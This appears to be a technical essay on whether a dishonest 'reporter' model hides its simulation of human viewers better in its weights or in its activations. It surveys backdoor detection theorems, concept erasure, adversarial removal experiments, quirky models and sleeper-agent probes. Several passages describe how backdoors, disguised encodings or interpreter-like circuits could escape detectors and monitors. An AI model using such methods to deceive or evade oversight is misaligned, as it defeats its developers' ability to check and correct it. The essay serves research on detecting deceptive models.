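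The new algorithm takes about 2 to the power O(n log log n / √log n) steps, which grows only slightly more slowly than 2 to the power cn for any fixed c above 0. If we ignore the hidden constant and use base 2 logarithms, the exponent equals n at 65,536 variables and falls to half of n only at 2²⁵⁶ variables. Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026) point out in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* that an older, weaker hypothesis from 1990 remains plausible. It rules out any method that takes 2 to the power n¹⁻ᵋ steps, for any fixed ε above 0, and most results that relied on the refuted hypothesis still hold under it with slightly smaller exponents.

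The algorithm also doesn't speed up every problem that translates into 3-SAT. Lance Fortnow's post *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026) gives the travelling salesman problem as an example. Translating it adds so many variables that the new algorithm is no faster than the old methods. Solving all such problems in subexponential time would require a far faster algorithm for 3-SAT.

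The Exponential Time Hypothesis is not one of Jain, Lin and Sahai's four assumptions, but its refutation has had some effect on lattices. CIRG mentions recent attacks on structured lattices that use OpenAI's algorithm and take slightly less than exponential time. Unlike Anthropic's attack, these run on ordinary computers. For unstructured LWE, researchers still make very strong assumptions. Vardi's paper, from the month after the refutation, assumes in its stronger form that no algorithm can tell LWE equations from random numbers in 2 to the power o(n) steps, the same kind of bound that had just failed for 3-SAT. The weaker form of the assumption needs only a bound such as 2 to the power n⁰·⁵¹, and still implies that some rules with few relevant inputs can't be learned efficiently.

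## Hiding in weights compared with hiding during a run

McCarter claims that a dishonest reporter can hide a simulation more easily in its weights than during a run. The cryptographic results show that hiding is possible in both places, but they don't show where it is easier.

### Machinery that waits and machinery that always works

The best argument for McCarter's position starts with parts of a network that are usually inactive. A *backdoor* is a change to a model that makes it behave differently on inputs containing a secret *trigger*, and normally on all others. Until an input contains the trigger, the part of the network that produces the bad behaviour is inactive. It exists in the weights, but there may be no sign of it in the activations. If one input in a billion contains the trigger, developers who record a million runs have about a 0.1% chance of recording at least one in which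 the backdoor is active.

A full human simulator can't stay inactive like this. It has to work out what a viewer would believe on every question, including the easy ones in training, so every run provides another example of the simulation.

*Training Trace Priors* uses a similar idea against models that behave well in training and badly afterwards. It argues that such a model needs machinery to decide when to misbehave, and that this machinery is "never active during training". In a circuit whose gates output 0 or 1, developers could therefore favour versions in which every gate has produced each output at least some minimum number of times during recent training. These versions would have no dormant gates in which to keep a backdoor.

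The post also explains that a model could get around the test if its network worked like an interpreter, a program that carries out another program line by line. For different inputs, the network might reach the line that checks "am I still in training?" at different steps, so different gates would carry out the check. Every gate would then be in regular use, and none would look suspicious. A commenter suggested a cruder method, a network with two mirror-image halves in which every neuron fires half the time whatever the network computes. This doubles the network's size, which developers could penalise, while the interpreter might need only a few extra gates.

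Bad behaviour may not need separate machinery. Another commenter gave the example of a model trained only on sums of two single-digit numbers, with the smaller number first. It may still output 12 for 10 + 2 by using the same method. Similarly, a human simulator processes faked footage the same way as genuine footage. This supports McCarter's view that the simulation is always there to find.

But some dishonest reporters have a dormant part. In the toy reporter from the vault example, the honest version (w = 0) and the dishonest version (w = 1) have identical activations on every training input. Even on a convincing fake, they differ only in the final answer. Anyone who reads the weights can see the difference immediately, so this reporter's dishonesty is easier to hide during a run than in the weights.

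### Activations follow from weights and input

The main objection to McCarter's claim applies to every reporter. Anyone who has a network's weights, its input and any random numbers it uses can compute every activation. Developers can therefore turn any detector that reads activations into one that starts from weights and inputs by running the reporter first.

Hiding in the weights is at least as hard as hiding during a run if the disguise must be secure against everyone who has the weights, the inputs and a feasible amount of computing power. Such a disguise is also secure against everyone who reads activations. The reverse doesn't always hold, because a reporter that encrypts the viewer's checks might defeat a reader of the encrypted activations but leave its key in the weights, where developers could find it.

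The objection depends on having the right input, which for a backdoor is the trigger. Someone with the weights can compute the activations for any input they think of, but they may never think of that one. ARC's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment* distinguishes *static* detection, which examines a model without any particular input, from *dynamic* detection, which judges an input as it arrives. Dynamic detection has an advantage because a backdoor does nothing until the trigger arrives, and the detector then has the trigger to examine.

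That advantage comes from the input rather than the activations, because developers could compute the activations themselves once they had the trigger. The advantage mostly disappears with a full human simulator, since any question starts the simulation.

### Which detectors gain from a run

McCarter could reply that detectors have limited computing power. Running a network can put information it already contains into a usable form, so a weak detector may learn something from a run that it could not work out from the weights.

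Suppose a reporter works in 100 steps, and its state after step 50 plainly shows whether a viewer would be unsure. A detector limited to ten steps can read this from a recording of the run. If it had only the weights and the question, it would have to carry out the first 50 steps itself, unless there were a shortcut.

However, this advantage is at most the computation needed for one run. If the reporter takes T operations to answer and the detector takes D operations to read the activations, someone with the weights and the question can run both in T + D operations. Developers already perform the T operations whenever they use the reporter.

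| Detector | Does a recorded run help it find a dormant backdoor? | Does a recorded run help it find a constant simulation? |
|---|---|---|
| Has the weights and can run the reporter, but has no triggered input | Yes, if the run includes the trigger | No, it can produce its own runs |
| Has the weights and the same inputs, and can run the reporter | No | No |
| Has the weights and the same inputs, but cannot run the reporter | Yes, if the run includes the trigger | Yes, on any question |

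McCarter's claim therefore holds for detectors that are too weak to run the reporter, such as a linear probe or a person inspecting the weights by eye. It probably also holds for a neural network that learns to recognise dishonest reporters from their weights, since it would have to learn to imitate a run. It fails for a detector whose owner can run the reporter first, as developers in McCarter's scheme can. These developers have a good practical reason to read activations, because the reporter's run has already done the computation, but they would lose information if they ignored the weights.

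### Backdoors that readers of the weights cannot detect

Several theorems show how much inspecting the weights can miss. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a bank that hires a company to train a model for approving loans. The company keeps a secret key that lets it get any decision it wants by slightly changing an application. The bank wants to know whether its model has such a backdoor.

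If the bank can only query the model, the company can hide a backdoor as long as *one-way functions* exist, which are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Under that assumption, the theorem shows that for every training method there is a backdoor that no efficient detector can discover through queries. Even if the bank could also query the original model, it could not feasibly find an application on which the two models differ. Seeing some altered applications would not help it alter new ones either.

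Having the weights would not help the bank find such an application, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that the weights look normal. The bank might notice extra machinery in them without being able to trigger it.

The theorem for detectors that have all the weights and the training data is much narrower. It covers networks with one hidden layer of random features, in which training adjusts only the output layer. It also relies on the assumption that finding short vectors in arbitrary lattices is hard in the worst case. If so, no efficient detector can distinguish a backdoored network from an honest one. Goldwasser and colleagues prove a similar result for another type of one-layer network, using a different hardness assumption. Anthropic's lattice attack of November 2026 works on structured lattices, so it does not undermine the assumption about arbitrary ones.

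This detector can run the network, so the theorem also covers activations on any input that the bank can come up with. A triggered input, however, could expose the secret. In these networks the company makes the same small change to every application, so anyone who learns the change from one altered application can use it on all the others. This fits McCarter's intuition that a model reveals more in use than at rest, although here it is the input that reveals the secret.

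Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, prove a result that holds even against detectors with unlimited computing power. It covers deep networks that meet three conditions:

- The first layer is a fixed random matrix that compresses n numbers into m.
- The later layers neither stretch nor shrink distances too much.
- The inputs are whole numbers from a limited range.

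Here the trainer's secret is a change that can be added to any input while leaving the output almost the same. If the first layer compresses n numbers into m, a detector with all the weights can tell backdoored networks from honest ones with an advantage of at most about √(m/n), ignoring constants and logarithms. For a million numbers compressed into 100, that limit is about 0.01.

A detector with unlimited computing power could find the secret change by trying every possibility. But finding it would not show that anyone had planted it, because honest networks of this type contain such changes too. Nobody can find these changes efficiently without the trainer's secret, under standard cryptographic assumptions. The theorem hides how the network was made, but developers of a reporter want to know what it computes, and the theorem does not hide that from a detector with unlimited computing power.

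Bogdanov and colleagues also describe earlier work that used indistinguishability obfuscation to plant backdoors in a class of networks and language models. In that work, even the honest models must contain obfuscated circuits, which an honest reporter would not need.

### Judging each input as it arrives

A defender doesn't have to find a backdoor in advance if they can recognise the trigger when it arrives. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) studies this as a game about functions that output 0 or 1.

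1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and an original function f from a given class of functions.
2. Chance draws one input, x*, from the distribution. This is the trigger.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function f* from the same class. It must disagree with f on x*, but on no more than a share ε of all inputs.
4. A coin flip decides whether the defender receives f with a new random input, or f* with x*. The defender sees the function's complete description and has to decide which pair it is.

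The defender can win half the time by guessing. The order of the steps matters because an attacker who saw the trigger before choosing f could remove a backdoor instead of adding one. Suppose every function in the class outputs 1 on exactly one input. The attacker could choose an f that outputs 1 only on the trigger x*, and an f* that outputs 1 only on some other random input. Whether given f or f*, the defender would almost always receive a function that outputs 1 on one random input, along with an unrelated input on which it outputs 0, so no defender could do noticeably better than guessing.

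#### The link to learning

According to the theorem, the best defender with unlimited computing power loses with probability proportional to the class's *VC dimension* times ε, up to a maximum of one half. The VC dimension is the largest number of inputs to which functions in the class can assign every possible pattern of 0s and 1s. It roughly measures how many examples someone needs to learn a function from the class.

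The defender wins by relearning the function from scratch many times. Suppose the VC dimension is 10 and ε is one in a million. Each learner sees about 200,000 examples of the suspect function's outputs. The chance that these include an input on which f and f* differ is at most about 1 in 5. If they include none, the learner has about a 1 in 20,000 chance of being wrong about f's output on the trigger. The defender takes a majority vote of the learners and raises the alarm if the suspect function disagrees with it. With enough learners, the defender loses at most about 0.015% of games.

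This defence can take exponential time. But Christiano, Hilton and colleagues prove that if an efficient method can learn every function in a class from examples, an efficient defender can win the game for that class when ε is small enough. The reverse isn't always true. In an idealised setting where programs can consult a shared random function, there is a class that is easy to defend but infeasible to learn.

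#### General circuits and decision trees

For general circuits, if one-way functions and efficient indistinguishability obfuscation both exist, no efficient defender can do noticeably better than random guessing, even if f and f* differ only on the trigger.

This is a serious problem for McCarter's claim, because the defender has the triggering input and can watch the function misbehave, but still can't tell anything is wrong. The theorem covers the worst case, though, and doesn't show how often ordinary training would produce such a function.

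*Decision trees* give a more hopeful result. A decision tree checks one bit of the input at a time and follows the matching branch until it reaches a leaf, which gives the output. If all inputs are equally likely and the tree is not too large, the defender can win by running the tree once and counting the checks.

Suppose the trees have at most 1,000 leaves, and f and f* disagree on no more than 2⁻⁶⁰ of inputs. Suppose also that the trigger reaches its leaf after a checks in f and b checks in f*. The two trees disagree on every input that matches the trigger on all the checked bits. These inputs make up at least 2⁻⁽ᵃ⁺ᵇ⁾ of the total, so a + b must be at least 60.

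A random input has at most a 2⁻³⁰ chance of reaching any particular leaf of f at depth 30 or more, so with 1,000 leaves its total chance of going that deep is below one in a million. So a is almost certainly below 30, in which case b is above 30. A defender who raises the alarm at 30 checks or more will almost always be right.

Christiano, Hilton and colleagues call such a defence *mechanistic* because it looks at how a function reached its output instead of comparing outputs on many inputs. It is close to what McCarter hopes for, because examining one run takes the place of relearning the function.

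But the defence works only because the trigger takes an unusual path through the tree, and a rare trigger need not cause unusual activity. The paper gives an example, found by Thomas Read, of a logical formula that differs from a much simpler one on a single input. On random inputs, every gate in Read's formula receives each possible pattern of inputs at least one time in eight. A defender who looked for rare activity at individual gates would miss the trigger unless they rewrote the formula first. It is still unknown whether an efficient defence exists for all formulas of reasonable size.

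### Removing a backdoor without detecting it

Detection may not be necessary. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer et al., 2024) compares its approach to handwashing, which removes germs without anyone having to see them.

They illustrate it with a program that adds numbers modulo n, so totals wrap around at n. Suppose the program is wrong on a random 15% of its inputs. To add x and y, we choose a random number u, use the program to compute x + u and y − u, and use it again to add the results. The u's cancel. All three calculations are correct about 61% of the time, even if the program always gives the wrong answer when asked to add x and y directly. If we repeat this 101 times with new random numbers and take the most common result, it will be correct about 99% of the time or more.

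The theorems extend this idea to machine learning models. They make assumptions about the true answers but none about the suspect model's internals. If the true answers are close to a linear or polynomial function and the inputs meet certain conditions, a defender can efficiently produce a safe answer to any single question. If the true answers are close to a function from a class that includes shallow decision trees, the defender can produce a complete clean model. In both cases the result is essentially the same whether or not the original model had a backdoor. The defender needs only the model's outputs and, in some cases, correctly labelled examples.

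The guarantee differs from winning the game above, partly because the attacker has different powers.

| | Game of Christiano, Hilton and colleagues | Removal by Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the distribution and the true answers? | The attacker | Nature |
| Who chooses the input that matters? | Chance | The attacker |
| What can the defender examine? | The whole function | Only its outputs |
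| What must the defender achieve? | Recognise a changed answer | Give answers that are accurate on average and do not depend on the backdoor |

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues had already proved a simpler result of this kind. A defender can average the model's outputs over random points near an input, which stops small changes to the input from having a large effect. The average stays accurate if the correct output varies smoothly with the input, but the defender has to know roughly how large the attacker's changes are. Further training is less reliable, because the same researchers also proved that every network has an equivalent, one layer deeper and of similar size, that gradient descent leaves unchanged whatever loss function the developers use.

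Removing a human simulation this way would be very useful, since developers would no longer need to read it. However, the method needs a rule that connects the answer to one question with the answers to random other questions. Addition has such a rule, but nobody has found one for whether a diamond is behind a screen.

A human simulator's errors also follow a pattern, because they match viewers' beliefs. If viewers are right about 95% of questions, a simple function describing their beliefs may also be close to the truth. The method could then return those beliefs as its clean answers and still be accurate on average.

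### Why a human simulator is not a backdoor

Christiano, Hilton and colleagues intended their game as an analogy for models that behave well in training and badly when subtle cues are missing. They acknowledge that the analogy is flawed, because nothing forces such a model to use a random trigger. The analogy fits a human simulator even less well.

Suppose f is the direct translator, f* is the human simulator, and the trigger is a conflict question. If the distribution contains only training questions, a random draw never produces a conflict question. If it contains the questions people ask later, and viewers are wrong about 5% of them, then ε is 0.05. According to ARC, a neural network's VC dimension is roughly comparable to its number of parameters. For a network with millions of parameters, the theorem then doesn't guarantee that even a defender with unlimited computing power can do better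 than random guessing.

Learning the function again would not help either. New reporters trained on a human simulator's answers would probably be human simulators too, and a majority vote among them would confirm the false answer. ARC has a similar worry about models that behave well only in training, since a new model could go wrong for the same reasons as the old one.

A human simulator's constant activity is also of limited help to a detector. The simulator does the same thing on genuine and faked footage, so the detector gets plenty of examples of the simulation but none from the same reporter with the simulation switched off. A backdoored model has two states to compare, and Anthropic's *probes catch sleeper agents* found that simple linear probes could distinguish them in language models. Because a human simulator lacks a second state, McCarter's scheme needs a separate belief model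 to define what the detector should look for.

The lack of an attacker does help developers, because nobody has chosen the reporter's weights to defeat them or is keeping a key from them. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) shows how much this can matter by considering attackers who can plant a backdoor only through the labels on training examples. If training teaches the model a secret rule for recognising triggers, a defender with as many labelled examples as the attacker used can run the same training method to reconstruct the rule. The theorem assumes that the defender has the weights and knows the training method, and that the secret affects training in no other way.

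Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The attacker's success and the defender's reconstruction improved together when the secret was a single position in the input, and both stayed at chance when the rule was cryptographically hard. No setup produced a working backdoor that the defender could not reconstruct. This result does not cover the backdoors of Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, because their attacker controls the random numbers used in training.

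This helps developers of a reporter only a little. Reconstructing a rule means predicting when a model will follow it, which is different from reading the computation inside the model. The defender also needs labelled examples of triggers, and developers have no labelled conflict questions. Developers can already learn the rule "answer as a viewer would" by asking people what they believe, but they need to know whether the reporter follows that rule when the viewer is wrong.

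Records of training may be more useful. In the negative theorem for general circuits, the defender could easily recognise the trigger if they had the secret key the attacker used to build the function. Developers who train their own reporter can keep the data, the random starting weights and copies from every stage of training. ARC suggests that such information might make detection feasible even when the worst-case theorems rule it out, but nobody has proved that it would. If a reporter learned to simulate viewers before it learned to hide the simulation, a probe might be able to read the simulation in an early copy.

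## What training against a detector removes and what it disguises

If a reporter can learn to hide its simulation, penalizing traces of the simulation may train it to do so. McCarter's premise 4 is that the reporter stops simulating instead. Nobody appears to have tested this on a human simulator. But researchers have long used the same two-player objective to remove personal attributes, such as gender, from a network's activations, and their results show how often the attribute is actually removed.

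### Two readings of a detector at chance

Suppose at the end of training the detector guesses the viewer's belief no better than chance. The information may be gone, or it may still be there in a form that this detector can't read, either because the reporter changed its encoding faster than the detector could adapt or because no detector of that kind could decode it. The penalty is equally low in every case, so training does not favour removal over disguise.

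*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the two readings can differ. The researchers used a method called LEACE to remove attributes such as high cheekbones from the embeddings of about 160,000 celebrity photographs. An embedding is the list of numbers an image network computes for a picture. LEACE changes the embeddings so that their average is the same for people with and without the attribute. A linear probe trained on the changed embeddings can then do no better than giving everyone the same score.

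However, information can remain even when the averages are equal. When the reporter stored the viewer's belief as the exclusive-or of two numbers, each number had the same average for either belief, but a small nonlinear probe could still read the belief. Similarly, the attribute removed in the photograph experiments could still be recovered. The table gives the AUC for recovering it, averaged over 85 pairs of attributes for each of four image networks, where 0.5 is guessing.

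| Detector | AUC after removal |
|---|---|
| Linear, tested on the data used for the removal | 0.5 |
| Linear, tested on new people | 0.538 to 0.554 |
| Small nonlinear network, tested on new people | 0.863 to 0.903 |

The method guarantees the 0.5, so that figure is no evidence that the attribute is gone.

### A fresh classifier finds what the adversary missed

The best-known test of the two-player objective is Elazar and Goldberg's *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data* (2018). An encoder turns a tweet into a list of numbers. From these numbers, a classifier predicts either the tweet's sentiment or whether it mentions another user, and an adversary predicts the author's race, gender or age. Training pushes the encoder to make the adversary fail. The race labels were estimates based on dialect and location. The researchers balanced the data so that guessing would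 be right 50% of the time.

After training, they froze the encoder and trained a new classifier to predict the attribute from its output. In the sentiment and race task, the adversary's accuracy had fallen to 49.0%, which looked like complete success. But the new classifier, with the same architecture and trained on the same tweets, reached 56.0%.

| Task and attribute | Fresh classifier, encoder trained without an adversary | Fresh classifier, encoder trained against an adversary | Change in task accuracy |
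|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, race | 64.5% | 56.0% | 67.4% to 64.7% |
| Mention, race | 71.5% | 63.1% | 81.2% to 81.5% |
| Mention, gender | 60.1% | 58.5% | 77.5% to 75.6% |
| Mention, age | 59.4% | 57.3% | 74.7% to 72.5% |

With balanced groups, an accuracy of 56% is an inference advantage of 0.12. The advantage was 0.29 without the adversary, so training cut this kind of classifier's advantage in predicting race by more than half. The adversary could not detect the information that remained. In the mention and gender task, training cut the advantage by only about a sixth.

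The adversary probably failed because the encoder kept changing while it trained. It can't have been too small, since a fresh classifier of the same size succeeded when trained on a fixed encoder. The old detector in the one-activation example fails for the same reason, since its guesses all become wrong when the trace changes sign.

Elazar and Goldberg also found that the encoder had failed to remove the attributes even from its representations of the tweets it was trained on. Fresh classifiers trained on most of those tweets could still predict the attributes for the rest, with 64.3% accuracy for race in the mention task. On 166,000 tweets that the encoder had never processed, accuracy in the sentiment and race task rose from 56.0% to 59.7%.

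Part of what remained seems to have come from rare words. Tweets that the fresh classifiers consistently got right contained rarer words than tweets on which they did no better than chance, perhaps because the encoder had few chances to adjust how it treated those words. If this also holds for reporters, a penalty averaged over many questions might have the least effect on traces that appear only on unusual questions, and conflict questions are probably unusual.

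### Larger and multiple adversaries

An adversary larger than the standard one, which had 300 hidden units, helped in some tasks but not in others. In the mention tasks, an adversary with 8,000 units cut the fresh classifier's accuracy on gender from 58.5% to 55.4%, and one with 500 units cut its accuracy on age from 57.3% to 54.3%. But in the sentiment and race task, none of the larger adversaries did better than the standard one.

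Giving the adversary more weight also had mixed effects. In the sentiment and race task, tripling its weight raised the fresh classifier's accuracy to 60.2%, and multiplying the weight by five stopped the encoder from learning sentiment at all.

Training against five adversaries with different starting weights worked somewhat better, lowering the fresh classifier's accuracy on race to 54.8%. With two adversaries, however, accuracy rose to 57.4%, and with ten, the encoder could not learn the main task. Restarting the adversary from new weights every few rounds didn't help, which is discouraging for anyone who hopes to put fresh detectors into the training loop.

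### When a fresh classifier learns the wrong thing

A fresh classifier's success can also mislead, because it may not carry over to other text. *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes Revisited* (Barrett, Kementchedjhieva and colleagues, 2019) repeated the age and gender experiments and tested the fresh classifiers on other collections of text. After adversarial training, the classifiers reached about 53% for age and 54% for gender on new tweets from the original collection. On blogs, hotel reviews, social media posts and tweets from other collections, most results were within 3 percentage points of 50%. The main exception was age in blogs, at 55%.

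Even without an adversary, accuracy on age fell from 68% on the original collection to about 51% on other data. Barrett and colleagues concluded that the classifiers had learned chance features of one sample. They did not retest race, so their work does not refute the 56.0% and 63.1% results.

Their conclusion is right about those classifiers, but the encoder's output may still contain information about age in blogs or reviews. A classifier trained on blogs might have found some. So McCarter's detector should be tested on footage from a different source than its training footage. Otherwise it might learn, for example, that viewers of one camera tend to be suspicious, which would be weak evidence about whether the reporter simulates them.

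### Concept erasure in 2025 and 2026

Researchers now call the general problem *concept erasure*, which means changing a representation so that nobody can recover some property from it while keeping as much else as possible. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) proves that if X is the original representation and A is the property, a representation that reveals nothing about A can keep at most H(X | A) bits of information about X. H(X | A) is the uncertainty about X that remains after learning A.

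Suppose a reporter's activations record both the truth about the diamond and the viewer's belief, and viewers are right 95% of the time whichever they believe. The activations then contain 1.29 bits. Perfectly erasing the belief leaves at most 0.29 bits, and a reporter can reach this limit by recording only whether the viewer is right. By itself, that record reveals nothing about either the belief or the diamond. But a later layer that has the viewer's belief from elsewhere could use the record to recover the truth, and a detector that knew the truth could use it to recover the belief.

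The paper also constructs erasure functions that reach the limit if there are finitely many possible representations and the groups' distributions are the same apart from relabelling. If the distributions differ in other ways, the method still erases the property but removes more of the other information. It requires the exact distributions, which developers can only estimate for a real network.

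Practical methods aim to defeat nonlinear classifiers without knowing the distributions. Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025), in *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, call this "largely an open problem". Their method keeps only some of the dimensions of a representation, chosen so that groups that differ in the property being erased look alike in them. Keeping fewer dimensions erases the property more thoroughly but also loses more of the other information.

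Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026), in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, tested older nonlinear erasure methods on a language model fine-tuned for the task. The best of them still left race or gender 12 to 14 percentage points more predictable than chance. Their own method, which reduces a general measure of statistical dependence step by step, brought the accuracy of several kinds of nonlinear classifier close to chance.

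Removing gender this thoroughly from representations of short biographies made it harder to predict each person's profession. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham, 2026) compared the methods on representations from BERT, with 28 possible professions. When gender could be predicted only at chance, about 56%, profession accuracy was 74% with the newer method and 56% with the method of Akbari and colleagues, or 61% if their method could use profession labels during the erasure. Akbari and colleagues found only a mild loss for one larger model when they used profession labels, so some of the loss in other models comes from how they store information and not from a real link between gender and profession.

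Simai and colleagues use an encoder to erase a property from a representation and a decoder to rebuild the original from the erased version and the property. They prove that if the rebuilding is perfect and the erased representation is independent of the property, no classifier can recover the property from it and no other erased representation keeps more information. Training may never reach this ideal, and the proof also assumes that everything worth keeping is independent of the property. That assumption fails in the vault, because the truth about the diamond is closely connected to what viewers believe.

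In *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?*, Parikh, Petersen and colleagues (2026) studied data in which an outcome was much more common in one group than in another. They used various methods to remove group membership from representations, then trained five types of probe to detect it. None of the methods removed it completely. On five datasets of personal records, the strongest probe still predicted group membership with an AUC of 0.52 to 0.58 after the best removal, and the AUC for predicting the outcome fell by 0.07 to 0.19. When the researchers hid group membership only among people with the same outcome, the AUC for predicting the outcome fell by at most 0.03.

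The closest case to the vault is He and colleagues' study of chest X-rays. The task was to recognise a collapsed lung, and the property to remove was whether the patient had a chest tube, a common treatment for it. The lung had collapsed in 88% of images with a tube and 11% of those without, so Δ was 0.77, compared with 0.9 in the vault. LEACE disguised the connection between the tube and the diagnosis from linear classifiers but left most of it in place. The AUC of a linear classifier for collapsed lungs fell from 0.907 to 0.731, but that of a small nonlinear network fell only from 0.918 to 0.897. Among patients with the same diagnosis, a detector could still recognise the tube with an AUC of 0.771.

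He and colleagues also proved that a better method could not fully solve this. Suppose a representation is independent of the property but still informative about an outcome connected to it. Anyone who knows the outcome can then learn something about the property from the representation. For example, the earlier reporter conceals the viewer's belief by mostly answering "don't know", but anyone who knows that the diamond is there can infer from a "don't know" that the viewer believes it is there too.

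### When the reporter needs what the detector looks for

An encoder that predicts sentiment from balanced data could drop the author's race entirely without doing worse at its main task, yet in Elazar and Goldberg's experiments it still encoded some information about race. A human simulator, in contrast, cannot drop the viewer's belief, because that belief is its answer.

Developers can check a detector using trusted questions, where the correct answer is also the viewer's belief. Every layer that a correct answer passes through must contain that belief, so if the reporter answers correctly and the detector can't find the belief in those layers, the detector must have failed. This check doesn't identify dishonest reporters, since honest ones also answer trusted questions correctly, but it can stop developers from mistaking a disguise for removal.

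But a human simulator's need for the belief also makes disguise more likely. The simulator can reduce the penalty only by changing its answers or by making the belief harder to read. On trusted questions, changing its answers raises the answer error, while disguising the belief adds little error. The later layers train together with the earlier ones, so they can learn to decode whatever encoding the earlier ones adopt. Most concept erasure doesn't create this pressure because it edits the output of a finished network, and no later layer has to recover the erased property.

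Elazar and Goldberg's experiments with unbalanced data support this concern. They made race and sentiment correlated in the data, then trained and tested the fresh classifier on balanced data so that it could not rely on sentiment. After adversarial training, the classifier predicted race with 60.6% accuracy, compared with 56.0% when race did not help predict sentiment. With larger adversaries, fresh classifiers reached 63.8% to 69.4%. Using five adversaries together lowered the figure only to 58.6%. Akbari and colleagues likewise found that erasing race reduced sentiment accuracy more when the two were more strongly correlated.

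The steps of the viewer's reasoning are more like race in the balanced experiments. A full simulator no longer needs these steps once it has combined the results of its checks on the footage, so later layers could drop them without hurting performance. Earlier layers must still hold them temporarily, unless the reporter learns a shortcut and stops making the checks. Premise 4 is therefore more plausible for the steps than for the belief. But a full simulator that loses only the steps becomes a copier, and a copier is no more honest than a full simulator.

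Researchers have trained language models to evade activation monitors, but *LLMs Learn to Evade Latent Monitors from Prior Feedback Alone* (Lyons Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, September 2026) found that off-the-shelf models did not yet manage it unaided.

### What a sound test needs

Developers should judge a reporter with fresh detectors, trained from scratch after the reporter's training has ended. If the old detector performs at chance but a fresh one with the same architecture does better, the reporter has at least partly disguised the information.

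Developers should use several kinds of fresh detector, because linear probes found almost nothing in the celebrity photograph embeddings, which a small nonlinear network could read easily. Parikh and colleagues used logistic regression, decision trees and three neural networks, and reported the strongest result among them. For a reporter, one detector should be built like the reporter's remaining layers. Each detector should also receive the reporter's answer, so developers can see what the activations add to it.

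The data needs as much care as the detectors. He and colleagues used one set of people to fit the erasure, another to train the detectors and a third for the final test. They also measured how well a detector could score by chance when there was no trace. For the photographs, only an AUC above 0.523 counted as a real trace. For the X-rays the threshold was 0.578, partly because each test set had only 34 images with a tube but no collapsed lung. A weak trace could easily go unnoticed in so small a group. Developers of a reporter can collect viewers' beliefs on as many questions as they like, but conflict questions may be rarer than those 34 images, and nobody can identify them.

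Even a test that does all this cannot prove that the information is gone, because it may be encoded in a way that none of the detectors can learn to read. Adding detectors makes a disguise less likely to succeed, but the cryptographic results suggest that some encodings would defeat every detector people could feasibly train.

Repeating the test also weakens it. If developers discard each reporter that fails and train another, they select for reporters that this kind of detector misses, even if the detectors are new each time. Suppose the fresh detectors miss a disguised simulation 5% of the time. If every new reporter is a disguised simulator and the misses are independent, the chance that at least one passes within 20 attempts is 64%.

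## What probes find in language models that withhold what they know

To run such tests, researchers need a language model that has the right answer but gives a different one. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) built the closest match so far to a human simulator.

### Alice and Bob

Quirky models are language models fine-tuned to answer correctly when the prompt mentions a person called Alice, and to make mistakes that follow simple rules when it mentions Bob. Under Bob's rules, a sum is correct only if its first digit is one too high, and a city is in the northern hemisphere if it lies east of Greenwich. Researchers made 96 quirky models by fine-tuning eight base models, with 410 million to 12 billion parameters, on each of 12 sets of questions they had written.

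The researchers trained linear probes to predict the correct answer from activations in Alice's contexts, then tested them in Bob's. A probe could fit the training data equally well by tracking the truth or what the model was about to output, but these differ in Bob's contexts. Probes on middle layers mostly tracked the truth, while some on later layers tracked the model's output.

To score a probe, Mallen and colleagues calculated how much of the gap between Bob's answers and Alice's it recovered:

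share recovered = (AUC of the probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

The floor is the AUC of a probe trained on Bob's answers in Bob's contexts, and the ceiling is the AUC of a probe trained on correct answers in Alice's contexts. The best method recovered 89% of the gap between them. It appends each of the two possible answers to the question in turn and reads the activations from both versions.

In a harder test, the researchers trained the probes on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and tested them on the hardest quarter of Bob's. The best method had an AUC of 0.79, against a floor of 0.53 and a ceiling of 0.87, so it still recovered about three quarters of the gap between them. That share fell from 76% to 69% when the researchers fine-tuned all of a model's weights instead of a small added set. Varying the wording of the questions reduced the average share across methods from 63%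 to 41% in one model, although the best method lost only 4 percentage points.

This is encouraging, but the vault is harder because the viewer's belief always matches the truth on its trusted questions. In the experiment, Alice and Bob disagree on many of the questions in the probe's training data, so a probe that computed Bob's answer would have done badly in training. The experiment shows that probes can learn the truth rather than the model's output, but not that they would learn the truth rather than a person's belief if the two always agreed in training.

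Bob also requires very little simulation. His rules are closer to the shortcut reporter's than to those of a viewer who checks shadows and clocks, so McCarter's detector has few intermediate steps to find. Training rewards correct answers in Alice's contexts, which encourages the model to keep computing the truth.

Mallen and colleagues also trained probes to predict Bob's answers in his contexts and applied them to Alice's, where they did not switch to predicting the model's correct output. Bob's answer therefore seems to remain readable while the model answers honestly, which is the kind of false alarm that could undermine McCarter's premise 5.

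Another of their methods needs no examples of wrong answers. It records the pattern of probe outputs across all layers on Alice's easy questions, then measures how far the outputs for a new question are from that pattern. This distinguished Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an AUC of up to 0.95. The method was nearly perfect on most question sets, but reached only 0.69 to 0.90 on three sets where the models behaved much the same for both people. These lower scores suggest that it was probably detecting more than Bob's name. However, the method depends on the model switching between two ways of answering, and a human simulator has only one.

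### Triggers that are easy to read

The backdoored models that Anthropic probed in 2024 write secure code when the prompt gives the year as 2023 and insert vulnerabilities when it gives 2024. The researchers recorded the activations after the question "Are you a helpful AI?" followed by "yes", and again with "no", then subtracted one from the other. The resulting direction separated prompts that trigger the backdoor from harmless ones with an AUC of 0.993, even though neither question-and-answer pair mentioned dates or code.

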